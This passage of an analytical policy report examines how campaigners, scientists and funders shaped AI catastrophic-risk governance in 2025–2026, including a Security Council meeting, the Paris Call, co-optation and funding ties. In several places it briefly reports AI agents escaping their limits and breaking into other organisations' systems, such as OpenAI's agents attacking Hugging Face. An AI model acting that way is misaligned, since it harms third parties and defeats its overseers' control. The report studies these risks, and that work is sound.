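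### Three executives and a scientist at the Security Council

On 23 September, France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke, followed by Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems two months earlier.

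Bengio was the strongest link between the campaigns and the official meeting. He attended as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel and had signed both the red lines call and the superintelligence statement. He told ambassadors that AI agents had taken actions that would be crimes if a human had committed them. He rejected the companies' claim that competition forced them to hurry, saying, "The race is not a law of nature." He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

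The executives asked for some of the same things. Altman wanted common standards, rapid incident reporting and proof of safety before companies build new systems. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. That is close to one of the red lines campaign's examples, but he had been warning about biological misuse for years, so the idea need not have come from the campaign. In Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Altman says that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions if AI is to be democratic.

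The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the company heads were admitting that the problem could not be left to them. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Like Støre and Haigh, he cited the industry's warnings rather than those of campaigners.

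The permanent members still disagreed widely. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted common rules and a global system of governance. Kratsios said worries about control were no reason to pause development or build new global structures. China's ambassador called for attention to both development and safety. Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Although the Council was a prominent place to raise the subject, it was unlikely to regulate AI because the United States or Russia could veto any binding decision.

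### The Paris Call of 9 November

Emmanuel Macron brought governments, companies and researchers together in Paris on 9 November. About 50 people took part, many by video, and the meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Accounts of who signed the Paris Call differ. Government.nl lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks*, counts six governments and ten companies, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but including the Japanese company Sakana AI. Some signatories may have joined or changed their minds as the text was being released. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the American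 treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models for risks including loss of control, and to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers committed to having ways to shut down their own models, including during training. Governments promised safe channels for employees to report serious dangers. They also recognised that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, both to protect the people harmed and to give companies legal certainty.

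The table compares the main outside demands with the two government statements.

| Demand | Nordic Call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on red lines | Absent | Absent |
| Prohibit superintelligence | Absent | Absent |
| Develop tools to slow the whole frontier | Absent | Each developer can restrict, pause or shut down its own models |
| Create an international body to verify compliance | UN members should "explore" one | Absent, though existing evaluation networks should cooperate more |
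| Test models independently | Mandatory before release | Developers support it "where appropriate" |
| Share reports of serious incidents | Requested | Promised, building on existing arrangements |

LawZero, the AI safety organisation that Bengio founded, was among the research groups that supported the Paris Call, but CeSIA objected that it was too weak. CeSIA, which is based in Paris and helps to run the red lines campaign, had spent a year seeking shared limits on risk, and the Call contains none. France had named AI safety as a priority of its G7 presidency, and the campaign had held one of its meetings at an event with official G7 approval. CeSIA therefore had some access to the process but did not get its main demand.

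The two reactions can be reconciled. An organisation that does safety research gains something from common evaluation methods and published findings even without a prohibition, while a group that campaigns for red lines can reasonably treat a text without them as a failure.

The signatories traced the text's origins to earlier official work, including the Security Council meeting, the Nordic Call and the commitments companies made in Seoul, but did not mention the red lines campaign. Governments can be influenced by a campaign without mentioning it, though the mine ban campaigners did get their coalition's name into a treaty.

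### Washington's alternative

The American government preferred to deal with companies directly. On 29 September, six days after Kratsios had rejected new global structures, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind, so the title is unrelated to the proposed ban.

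In early December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord includes Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris, and has deadlines that the Paris Call lacks.

The 2023 letter called for outside auditors, so the accord gives campaigners part of what they wanted, but there is no evidence yet that their campaigning led to it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had asked Washington to support an international effort, but the accord gives other countries no role in setting or checking the standards. If the accord works, it will strengthen the argument that a treaty is unnecessary. Its weakness is that the companies can withdraw from it, as they can from the Paris Call.

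### How much influence the campaigners had

The campaigners and scientists had moderate influence on the agenda by Betsill and Corell's indicators. They had spent three years arguing that people might lose control of AI, and they had proposals ready when the incidents of 2026 led governments to look for them. Bengio made the argument in the Security Council himself. The red lines campaign deserves less of the credit, since its central term appears in neither government statement. There is good evidence that PauseAI and the superintelligence statement drew public attention, but little evidence that they affected either government statement.

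Loss of control would probably have reached the UN's agenda in September 2026 even without the 2025 campaigns, because the companies had disclosed break-ins by their own systems and their chief executives were asking for help. Campaigners could answer that they had persuaded the executives first, so Støre was repeating their message without knowing it. Altman and Amodei did sign the 2023 extinction statement, which a campaign group had written. But Amodei had co-written research on accidents in AI systems in 2016, long before these campaigns began, so they cannot have introduced him to the problem.

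The campaign had little influence on outcomes. Governments have not agreed on a single red line, and neither statement opens negotiations on one, so the campaign will almost certainly miss its end-of-2026 deadline. The best candidate for a larger success was the international institution in the Nordic Call, but the Paris Call, which Norway and Finland signed seven weeks later, does not mention it.

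## How outside voices are absorbed

CeSIA had some access to French diplomacy before the Paris Call, but the text contained none of the shared limits CeSIA wanted. A group in that position may have lost the argument, or its hosts may have co-opted it to make the process look open.

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic account of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US federal agency that built dams, sold electricity and promoted better farming in a poor region. *Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964) quotes his definition of co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to avert threats to its stability or existence.

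Formal co-optation gives outsiders the appearance of power. An agency uses it when it needs legitimacy or a convenient way to reach the public. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, worked through county farmers' associations, which helped run its fertiliser trials but had little say in its policy.

In informal co-optation, an organisation shares actual power, usually with a group strong enough to cause trouble. The TVA left its farm programme largely to the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. Their support protected the agency from local opposition. In return, the TVA sided with them against federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers, and it gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs.

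Campaigners who complain of co-optation usually mean the formal kind. Britain's AI taskforce came closer to the informal kind in 2023, when it recruited Ian Hogarth and Paul Christiano and gave them a say in what the government would study. Formal co-optation can also change the institution, because people given a public role may start to use that role. Selznick therefore expected leaders to try to control the people they brought in.

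### A keynote in Geneva

A host can make a critic's access conditional on restraint. The best-documented AI example is that of Abeba Birhane, the Dublin researcher who was later on the programme of the Workers' AI Counter Summit. In July 2025 she was due to give a keynote at AI for Good, a Geneva summit organised by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025) reports that she had turned down the summit's yearly invitations to join panels but accepted the keynote because it would let her make her own case.

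In *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, Birhane (2025) writes that she sent an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead. Two hours before the talk, organisers told her to cut material or switch to a conversation without slides. She removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes" and dropped a slide about Meta's alleged use of illegally downloaded data. She refused to remove a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers told her to withdraw, then changed their minds about ten minutes later. Birhane suspects they relented because another speaker had suggested she call The New York Times.

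In a brief public statement, the ITU said that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" on technology's role in society. Coda Story, which printed the statement, noted that the ITU did not deny demanding cuts.

Nearly all the detail comes from Birhane, but she published both versions of her slides, and the ITU's statement does not contradict her. A UN agency has its own reasons to stop a speaker from accusing a member state of genocide, but they do not explain the objection to company logos. There is no evidence that any company asked for the cuts, so the organisers may have guessed what their industry guests would dislike.

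Digital Watch's summary of the talk, *AI for social good* (2025), shows that she still argued that AI systems consistently harm marginalised communities, with welfare algorithms as her main example. But she told Goudarzi that she did not expect another invitation, and other speakers may conclude that similar criticism would put their own invitations at risk.

Such restraint seldom leaves written evidence such as edited slides. *How does single party dominance influence civil society organisations' engagement strategies?* draws on interviews with people in a part of Europe where one party had long governed. Some said they toned down criticism of the government because managers in their own organisations belonged to the party and might report what they said.

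### Borrowed words and full halls

Officials and companies can also adopt a campaign's vocabulary without its content. Diplomats kept the word "control" from "meaningful human control" but dropped most of the conditions that Article 36 had attached to it. At the New Delhi summit, the journalist Karen Hao accused AI companies of doing the same with "regulation". Her example, reported by Alanoca and Okolo, was Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in her view supports regulation only in the form of voluntary standards.

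Altman's record partly supports Hao's accusation. In 2023 he asked the US Senate to license the most capable models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The accusation has been harder to defend since September 2026, when he called at the Security Council for proof of safety before companies build new systems. Supporting a law that required such proof would rebut the accusation better than his speech did.

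Organisers can present attendance as proof of consultation. IT-Online (2025) reported that more than 11,000 people from 169 countries came to AI for Good and another UN meeting held alongside it. It quoted the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as saying that the summit had shown how dialogue can lead to "inclusive cooperation". Of the 82 speakers on the main stage, Birhane counted 37 from industry, five from universities and three from civil society. Neither count measures influence, but the speaker list shows whom the organisers wanted the audience to hear.

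Groups that attend consultations differ from those that don't. In a survey for *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, only 17 per cent of respondents said their organisations tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. Many lacked money and technical staff. Groups in poorer countries also mentioned travel costs, visas and the dominance of English. A consultation can therefore draw many people from many countries and still miss most of the organisations that its hosts say they have consulted.

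### Who pays for AI safety work

Dependence on funders may matter more than any of this, because their funding has grown so fast. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

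The table uses the broader estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Some money appears twice because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of money and ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
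| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss non-profit that also invests in companies |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100m | More than a dozen donors; refuses money from major AI companies and their staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round |

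Coefficient accounts for a little over half of the spending Manifund expects in 2026. Much of the money pays for research and training, so these figures overstate what campaigners receive. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

A group with several funders may still depend on a few people. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's main supporters. Moskovitz now provides much of the money for two of these three funders.

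Funders can shape a movement by choosing whom to pay, without asking anyone to change an opinion. Disha Verma, who works on technology policy in India, told CIVICUS that plenty of money is available for people who want to build a safety institute or draw up red lines. For those who argue that police or welfare offices should not use AI at all, she said, "There is no money". This is one person's experience, but it fits the complaint from groups concerned with present harms that the other side has far more resources.

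Some funders also set limits on tone. Manifund reports that the company running the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds does not want to recommend work likely to "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". In 2026 the company invited nine outside organisations to give opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It later said it had wrongly suggested in earlier messages that the panel could veto grants, when the panel had no power to decide anything. The panel fits Selznick's idea of formal co-optation, although nothing suggests that the company meant to mislead the panel's members.

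### Staff in government offices

Philanthropists also pay for people who work inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with money from Open Philanthropy, was paying fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal departments. Horizon said it did not promote particular policies. Two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were supporting AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

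A congressional office with few technical staff benefits from either programme. But the funder can influence which experts a legislator meets first, which is closer to Selznick's informal co-optation than a seat on a panel is. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient, described a slower version of this process in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He said regulators might later hire the experts philanthropists are paying now.

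Anthropic has begun to place people in charities too, through a programme of fellows in non-profit organisations, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Does catastrophic-risk advocacy serve the companies?

Critics say that warnings of catastrophe help the companies that civil society groups claim to be restraining. They argue that talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, draws attention away from present harms and may lead to licensing rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, said in 2023 that some large companies were promoting fear of extinction because heavy regulation would hurt their competitors.

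Personal and financial ties give the charge some force. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025. Employees of Coefficient, the research group Redwood Research and other safety organisations gave money directly to candidates in the 2026 midterm elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. An Anthropic employee supplied all the initial money for one related political committee. Transformer, which covers the field, discloses that Coefficient is its main donor.

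Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company was valued at $965 billion in June 2026, according to Fortune. Smith cites an estimate that planned share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets, with Coefficient as one of the two main channels for spending them. The Next Web concluded that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so the budgets of groups that examine the companies may fall if share prices do.

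Dependence can also begin before any money arrives. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes donors and charities already planning around gifts that may never come. A charity that hopes for such a gift has a reason to criticize Anthropic less, though no one has yet shown that any charity has done so.

Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Coefficient Giving says it now gives the shares it gets from charitable investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it keeps no stake in them. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Giving the shares away removes one conflict of interest, but future donors who own Anthropic stock would still have an interest in the company.

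Civil society groups' best reply to the charge that they have been absorbed is that they ask for things most companies oppose. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and exposed them to legal penalties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute want to stop work that all these firms are paying for.

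This record makes it hard to believe that the movement as a whole acts for the industry. The evidence better supports the narrower criticism that a few donors with ties to Anthropic help decide which risks and remedies get the most money. That criticism would hold even if every grantee said what it believed.

### Technology money in digital rights and ethics groups

The same question applies to groups concerned with present harms. Technology companies partnered with the AI Fringe in 2023. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that EleutherAI, a non-profit that works on AI transparency and policy, has taken grants from Open Philanthropy and from the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI.

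In 2017 the American think tank New America parted ways with Barry Lynn and his team, who studied monopolies, after Lynn praised a European fine on Google. The New York Times reported that Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied that Google had influenced the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues. Outsiders could not tell whether she was right, but such a dispute may make a donor's other grantees cautious either way.

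Company money does not always have that effect. After the Geneva dispute, the organisers of MozFest invited Birhane to give her full talk, according to the podcast *Abeba Birhane*. The Mozilla Foundation runs the festival, and its commercial subsidiary earns most of its income from Google, whose name was on one of the logos Birhane had fought to keep. Google pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

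Some groups try to avoid the problem by choosing their donors. METR, which tests advanced models, moved away from Open Philanthropy's money and turned to other foundations for funding, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. But METR still needs companies to let it examine their models, and they can refuse.

### The tobacco treaty's rule

Governments chose to keep the tobacco industry at a distance. In 2000 an inquiry for the World Health Organization (WHO) used internal company papers, made public through American lawsuits, to show that tobacco firms had spent years undermining the WHO's work, partly through supposedly independent experts and organisations. In 2003 governments adopted the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which now has more than 180 members. Article 5.3 obliges members to protect their tobacco control policies from the "commercial and other vested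 interests of the tobacco industry".

In 2008, members agreed on detailed guidelines, which assume that the tobacco industry's interests and public health can never be reconciled. Under these, officials should meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and should make those meetings public. They should also refuse partnerships, company money and voluntary codes offered in place of law.

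The rule has had some success. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Citing Article 5.3, the WHO refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. Without such a rule, each health ministry would have had to decide for itself whether the money was acceptable.

Compliance elsewhere is patchy. The European Ombudsman found in 2015 that most European Commission departments other than health did not routinely publish their meetings with tobacco lobbyists. In 2023 anti-tobacco groups reported in an international index that industry interference had increased in more countries than it had decreased. Smoking has declined in much of the world, but taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws explain much of the decline, and any effect of Article 5.3 is hard to isolate.

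AI policy could not easily copy all of Article 5.3. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and a health ministry needs little from the firms that make them. Governments that want to test AI models need the companies' cooperation, as Britain's institute found, and many supporters of regulation also expect AI to do a great deal of good. Its disclosure provisions would be easier to adopt. A summit host could disclose its meetings with companies and who paid for each event. But Article 5.3 binds only governments, so a similar rule for AI would leave charities free to accept company money unless they made rules of their own.

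### Telling co-optation from compromise

Campaigners have to give something up in most negotiations, so a softer position does not prove that anyone has co-opted them. Researchers can look for signs of co-optation in the public record.

| What to check | Suggests co-optation | Suggests compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | The group drops one soon after access or funding begins, without explanation | The group trades one for a concession, or explains what changed its mind |
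| Results | Invitations, thanks and familiar words | A clause, deadline or budget that it asked for |
| Criticism | The group stops criticising its host or funder by name | The group goes on doing so |
| Leaving | The group stays however little it gains | The group sets conditions and leaves if its host ignores them |
| Similar groups | Those without access keep the old demand | Those without access change too |

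The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) gave up its demand for a comprehensive nuclear convention because the nuclear powers would not negotiate, so access to those governments cannot explain the change. In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology companies, and said publicly that it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes.

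By the same signs, CeSIA does not seem to have been absorbed. It kept its demand for red lines after gaining access to officials, and it criticised the Paris Call, which its own country's president promoted. Its record does not look like a compromise either, because its access had not won any concessions.

On this evidence, CeSIA failed to persuade the French government, but the government did not co-opt it. The red lines call was already vague about what governments should prohibit when it launched, before most of the campaign's contacts with officials, so those contacts are unlikely to have made it vague. The government may still have benefited, since it can cite its meetings with critics as a sign of openness. A fuller check would compare CeSIA's private proposals to French officials with its public ones, because a group can soften its demands in a meeting and keep them unchanged on its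 website.

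## What the cases share and what follows for independent voices on AI catastrophe

Outside groups changed agreed texts most clearly when governments sponsored their demands and no single opponent could block them. They influenced behaviour less often, and mostly where it was easy to comply. The text and behaviour columns in the table include only changes that campaigners probably helped cause.

| Case | Main demand | Outside method | Sponsoring states | Decision rule | Agenda-setting | Text changed | Behaviour changed | Strength of evidence |
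|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mines | Total ban | NGO coalition working with delegations | Canada, Austria, Norway, South Africa | Two-thirds majority if consensus failed | High | Yes, including the definition of a mine | Yes, among members | Strong on text, moderate on behaviour |
| Nuclear weapons | Ban treaty | Lobbying in capitals, fringe events | Austria, Mexico, at first Norway | Two-thirds majority if consensus failed | High | Probably in part | Some investors, no arsenals | Strong on process, weak on behaviour |
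| Debt | Cancel the poorest countries' debts | Mass petition, church lobbying | Britain, Canada, later the United States | Agreement among creditors, then national budgets | High | Yes, but conditions stayed | Yes, mostly after the deadline | Strong for the US vote, moderate elsewhere |
| Climate counter-summits | Climate debt, a new economic system | Rival summits, marches | Bolivia | Consensus | Low | At most one clause | None found | Strong evidence of little influence |
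| Autonomous weapons | Binding treaty | NGO coalition, researchers' letter | Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | Consensus | High | Some vocabulary, not binding | None found | Strong on vocabulary, moderate on agenda |
| Bletchley and Seoul | Act on catastrophic risk; rival groups stressed present harms | Open letters, fringe and counter-summit | Britain, South Korea | Each state chose whether to sign | High for catastrophic risk | A few phrases | State testing of models, in part | Moderate |
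| Paris to Dublin | Wider agenda, a voice for workers and the public | Consultations, fringe events, counter-summits | None for the main demands | Each state chose whether to sign | Low | None traced | None traced | Strong for one union speaker, weak otherwise |
| AI red lines | Agreement on prohibitions by the end of 2026 | Open letters, UN events, scientists' testimony | Norway, Finland and France, for weaker texts | Each state chose whether to sign | Moderate | No red lines | None traced | Moderate on agenda, weak on text |

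Both weapons bans came from forums with a majority rule. But campaigners and their allies look for such a forum when they already have a majority, so their success there partly reflects existing support rather than the rule itself. A majority rule also doesn't make absent governments comply, as the nuclear ban shows.

How much governments lose by complying explains the behaviour column better. Most governments could give up land mines and unpayable debts with little loss, whereas nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and autonomous drones matter far more to the governments that have them. Campaign size explains less. Tens of thousands of people went to the climate counter-summits with almost no effect on the texts, while a few Irish trade unionists got a speaker onto an official programme.

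A sponsoring government seems necessary, but it also needs allies. Bolivia had to defend the Cochabamba proposals alone, whereas dozens of governments supported Canada and Austria.

Eight cases cannot settle any of this, particularly because researchers and campaigners tend to write about famous successes, such as the campaign against land mines and Jubilee 2000. Campaigns that never found a sponsor leave few records, so the table cannot show how often campaigns succeed.

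### Surveys of many organisations

A random sample avoids some of the bias towards famous campaigns. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) surveyed groups involved in the central bodies of the UN, the UN Environment Programme and three regional organisations (the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States). The researchers approached 900 groups between December 2011 and July 2012 and received 423 completed questionnaires. Each group rated its own impact on policy from 1 to 10, in the body where it was most involved. The researchers then looked for characteristics associated with higher ratings.

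Access to decision-makers had the most consistent effect. Groups with many opportunities to take part rated their influence higher than groups with none, by about 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at the Environment Programme and 3.6 in the regional organisations. At the UN, groups that very commonly supplied expertise or information about people's views rated their influence about 2.3 points higher than groups that supplied neither. Groups active while policy was being formulated tended to report more influence, which fits Rietig's finding about academics at the climate talks.

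Neither a large staff nor efforts to mobilise public opinion made a consistent difference. In the regional organisations, groups that relied more on media work, campaigns and protest reported less influence. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that groups turn to publicity when officials will not hear them. They explain the whole pattern as an exchange in which officials need information and give access to the groups that provide it. In 19 interviews, UN and government officials mostly said the same. A French representative called loud messages "useless" if diplomats could not use them.

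These results favour quiet expertise over protest, but several features of the study weaken that conclusion:

- The ratings are the groups' own. Groups that live on membership fees, and so have most reason to boast, did not rate themselves higher, but this check would miss exaggeration common to all of them.
- Influence may bring access as well as the reverse, and a single survey cannot show which came first.
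- Each group rated only its own impact. If a protest frightened officials into listening to a quieter organisation, the quieter organisation would report the influence.
- The sample includes business associations, and much of the work it covers is routine. Presidents and prime ministers at a summit have voters to worry about, unlike many UN officials.

Civil society groups can also have access without influence. When CIVICUS surveyed such groups about international organisations for its *SOCS 2014 IGO Scorecard Results* (2014), their most common complaints included that member states overrode them and that consultations produced nothing.

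Counter-summits do worse, even in the opinion of people who attend them. For *Globalisers from Below*, Pianta and Silva (2003) collected 147 questionnaires from organisations involved in what they call parallel summits, handing them out at gatherings in Genoa, Perugia and Porto Alegre in 2001 and 2002 and emailing more than 1,000 addresses. About 35 per cent of respondents thought they had had a strong effect on civil society itself, and almost 30 per cent on public opinion, but respondents reported no major effect on official summits or their decisions. Asked about the main weaknesses of their events, 43 per cent mentioned policymakers' lack of attention.

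Pianta and Silva's questionnaire was long and in English, and they could not make the sample representative. More radical groups and temporary coalitions rarely replied. But the respondents had good reason to claim success, and Pianta and Silva worked with two Italian organisations in the movement, so the admission about official summits is believable. The survey also supports the defence offered by Klimaforum09's organisers, since about two-thirds of respondents said they attended to build networks.

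Pianta and Silva also compiled a list of 110 such events between 1988 and early 2003. Of those held in the last 15 months of that period, 58 per cent did not accompany an official summit. Many organisers had apparently stopped trying to influence a particular meeting and begun to set their own timetables.

Protesters may do better when they want talks to fail. Pianta's *Slowing trade* gives the example of the World Trade Organization's 2003 conference in Cancún, which collapsed amid widespread protest. Rich countries were divided and a large group of poorer ones was resisting, so, as with the investment agreement, protesters were not the only cause. One important government can end a negotiation by walking out, but a treaty needs many to agree. Groups that warn of AI catastrophe want governments to agree on something, so they have the harder task.

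### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, and most of them are in the United States or China. Having so few people to persuade should make persuasion easier, but an agreement without those two countries would leave most of the dangerous work untouched. Each member of the land mine treaty could give up or clear its own mines, or at least promise never to lay any, whereas most governments that signed the Nordic Call have no frontier developer to restrain.

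They do have other kinds of leverage. AI companies want customers in Europe and sites for data centres. The Netherlands, which signed the Paris Call, is home to ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The states that banned nuclear weapons controlled nothing that the nuclear powers needed so badly. But using this leverage would be expensive, and Washington could retaliate.

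The speed of AI development is a problem for any strategy that depends on gradual changes in norms. Little more than three years passed between the release of GPT-4 and the five-day break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The campaign against autonomous weapons is more than 13 years old and still has no treaty. Governments can move faster. Canada's allies went from Axworthy's invitation to a signed ban in 14 months, but the object they banned was simple to define. A legal limit on AI capabilities could be out of date before it entered into force, so the drafters would need a way to revise it without negotiating a new treaty each time.

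Campaigners also have to persuade people about a harm that has not happened. Doctors could show diplomats the injuries that landmines caused. The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can escape their limits and break into other organisations' systems, but someone can accept those reports and still doubt that such systems will one day cause mass death. The ban on blinding lasers shows that a ban is possible without visible victims, but nobody seriously disputed that those lasers would blind people.

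Verification is harder for AI than it was for mines. The Red Cross could persuade governments to accept a mine ban without an inspection system, partly because a country that cheated would gain little. Governments that expect superintelligence to bring decisive military or economic power would fear that a rival was training it in secret. Inspectors could find the largest data centres by their size and electricity use, but they couldn't tell from outside what the chips were computing. Developers may also learn to get the same capability from fewer chips.

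Independent scientists could offer governments something they lack here, as the Pugwash scientists did with their seismic stations. A method that let American and Chinese inspectors check data centres in each other's countries without exposing either side's secrets would be comparably useful. Offering it would also fit the exchange of information for access that Tallberg and colleagues describe. But as the test ban talks showed, a technical solution may not be enough by itself.

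### Warnings from inside the companies

Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the people building it, whereas manufacturers did not lead the campaign against land mines. The nearest predecessors of these insiders are the physicists who tried to restrain the use of the atomic bomb. In 2026 the insiders reached ministers more easily than campaigners did, but company heads can also use the attention to promote the remedies they prefer.

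Employees can put pressure on a company in a way no outside group can, by refusing to do the work. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed six years of activism by researchers and engineers and attributed its successes to a shared culture and to their bargaining power, since companies were competing for scarce talent. In 2018, for example, after thousands of its employees objected, Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, though no treaty required it to do either. Google dropped the promise in 2025.

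Both conditions that Belfield identified could weaken. Companies have hired many people who never belonged to the original research community, and an engineer's threat to resign will matter less if AI systems can do more of the work. Independent groups can still help employees who want to speak, for example by giving legal advice or checking technical claims before a journalist publishes them. They could also press the governments that signed the Paris Call to keep their promise to set up safe reporting channels.

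### How far the weapons analogy goes

The analogy with banned weapons is weakest when applied to AI in general. A land mine has almost no peaceful use, so governments gave up little when they made it shameful to own one. The same governments want AI in hospitals and schools. A stigma against "AI" would have no clear target, and officials would resist it.

It also fits loss of control poorly. Humanitarian law restrains people who choose to use a weapon, but a company might lose control of a system nobody meant to use for harm. Preventing that looks more like nuclear reactor or aviation safety, where regulators license activities, investigate accidents and revise the rules. Proposals modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency reflect this, although the agency works with states that have accepted its inspections.

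The analogy is much stronger for particular uses of AI. Price found that the mine campaigners had grafted their ban onto older prohibitions. Governments already outlaw biological weapons, so a rule against using AI to develop them would extend an existing taboo. A rule that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons would be similar, and nuclear-armed states might accept it because none of them wants to lose control of its arsenal. Both rules would be real gains, but neither would stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model, and together they would achieve far less than the red lines campaign or the Future of Life Institute wants.

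The analogy also survives in the politics of negotiation, since military powers have resisted limits on autonomous weapons much as they resisted earlier bans.

### Private access or a mass campaign

Groups that worry about catastrophe disagree about how to use their limited time. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and researchers who advise governments mostly work in private. This lets them correct a technical mistake before it gets into a draft, and an official can change position without seeming to give in to protesters. The survey by Tallberg and colleagues supports this approach, as does the way a research group's term for self-copying AI reached the Seoul statement.

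Some campaigners object that private advice lets ministers hear a warning and do nothing, while the public never learns that anyone gave it. Private advisers also risk co-optation. The best reply is that some work, such as testing a model before its release, is impossible from outside. Advisers can reduce the risk of co-optation by publishing the same demands they make in private. But officials have little reason to make concessions to an independent group for expertise that companies can also provide.

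A mass campaign seeks leverage from voters, who appear receptive in polls. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an event at Harvard University, compares earlier polls that used the wording of the 2023 extinction statement. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The samples and dates differ too much to show a trend.

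Respondents can agree with a survey statement without giving anything up, and perhaps few people vote on the issue. Wanting regulation also does not imply support for a treaty. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rightly uses separate questions for the two, one on whether AI requires regulation and another on whether the respondent's country should work with others even if it loses some sovereignty. An American could easily support regulation but oppose that kind of cooperation.

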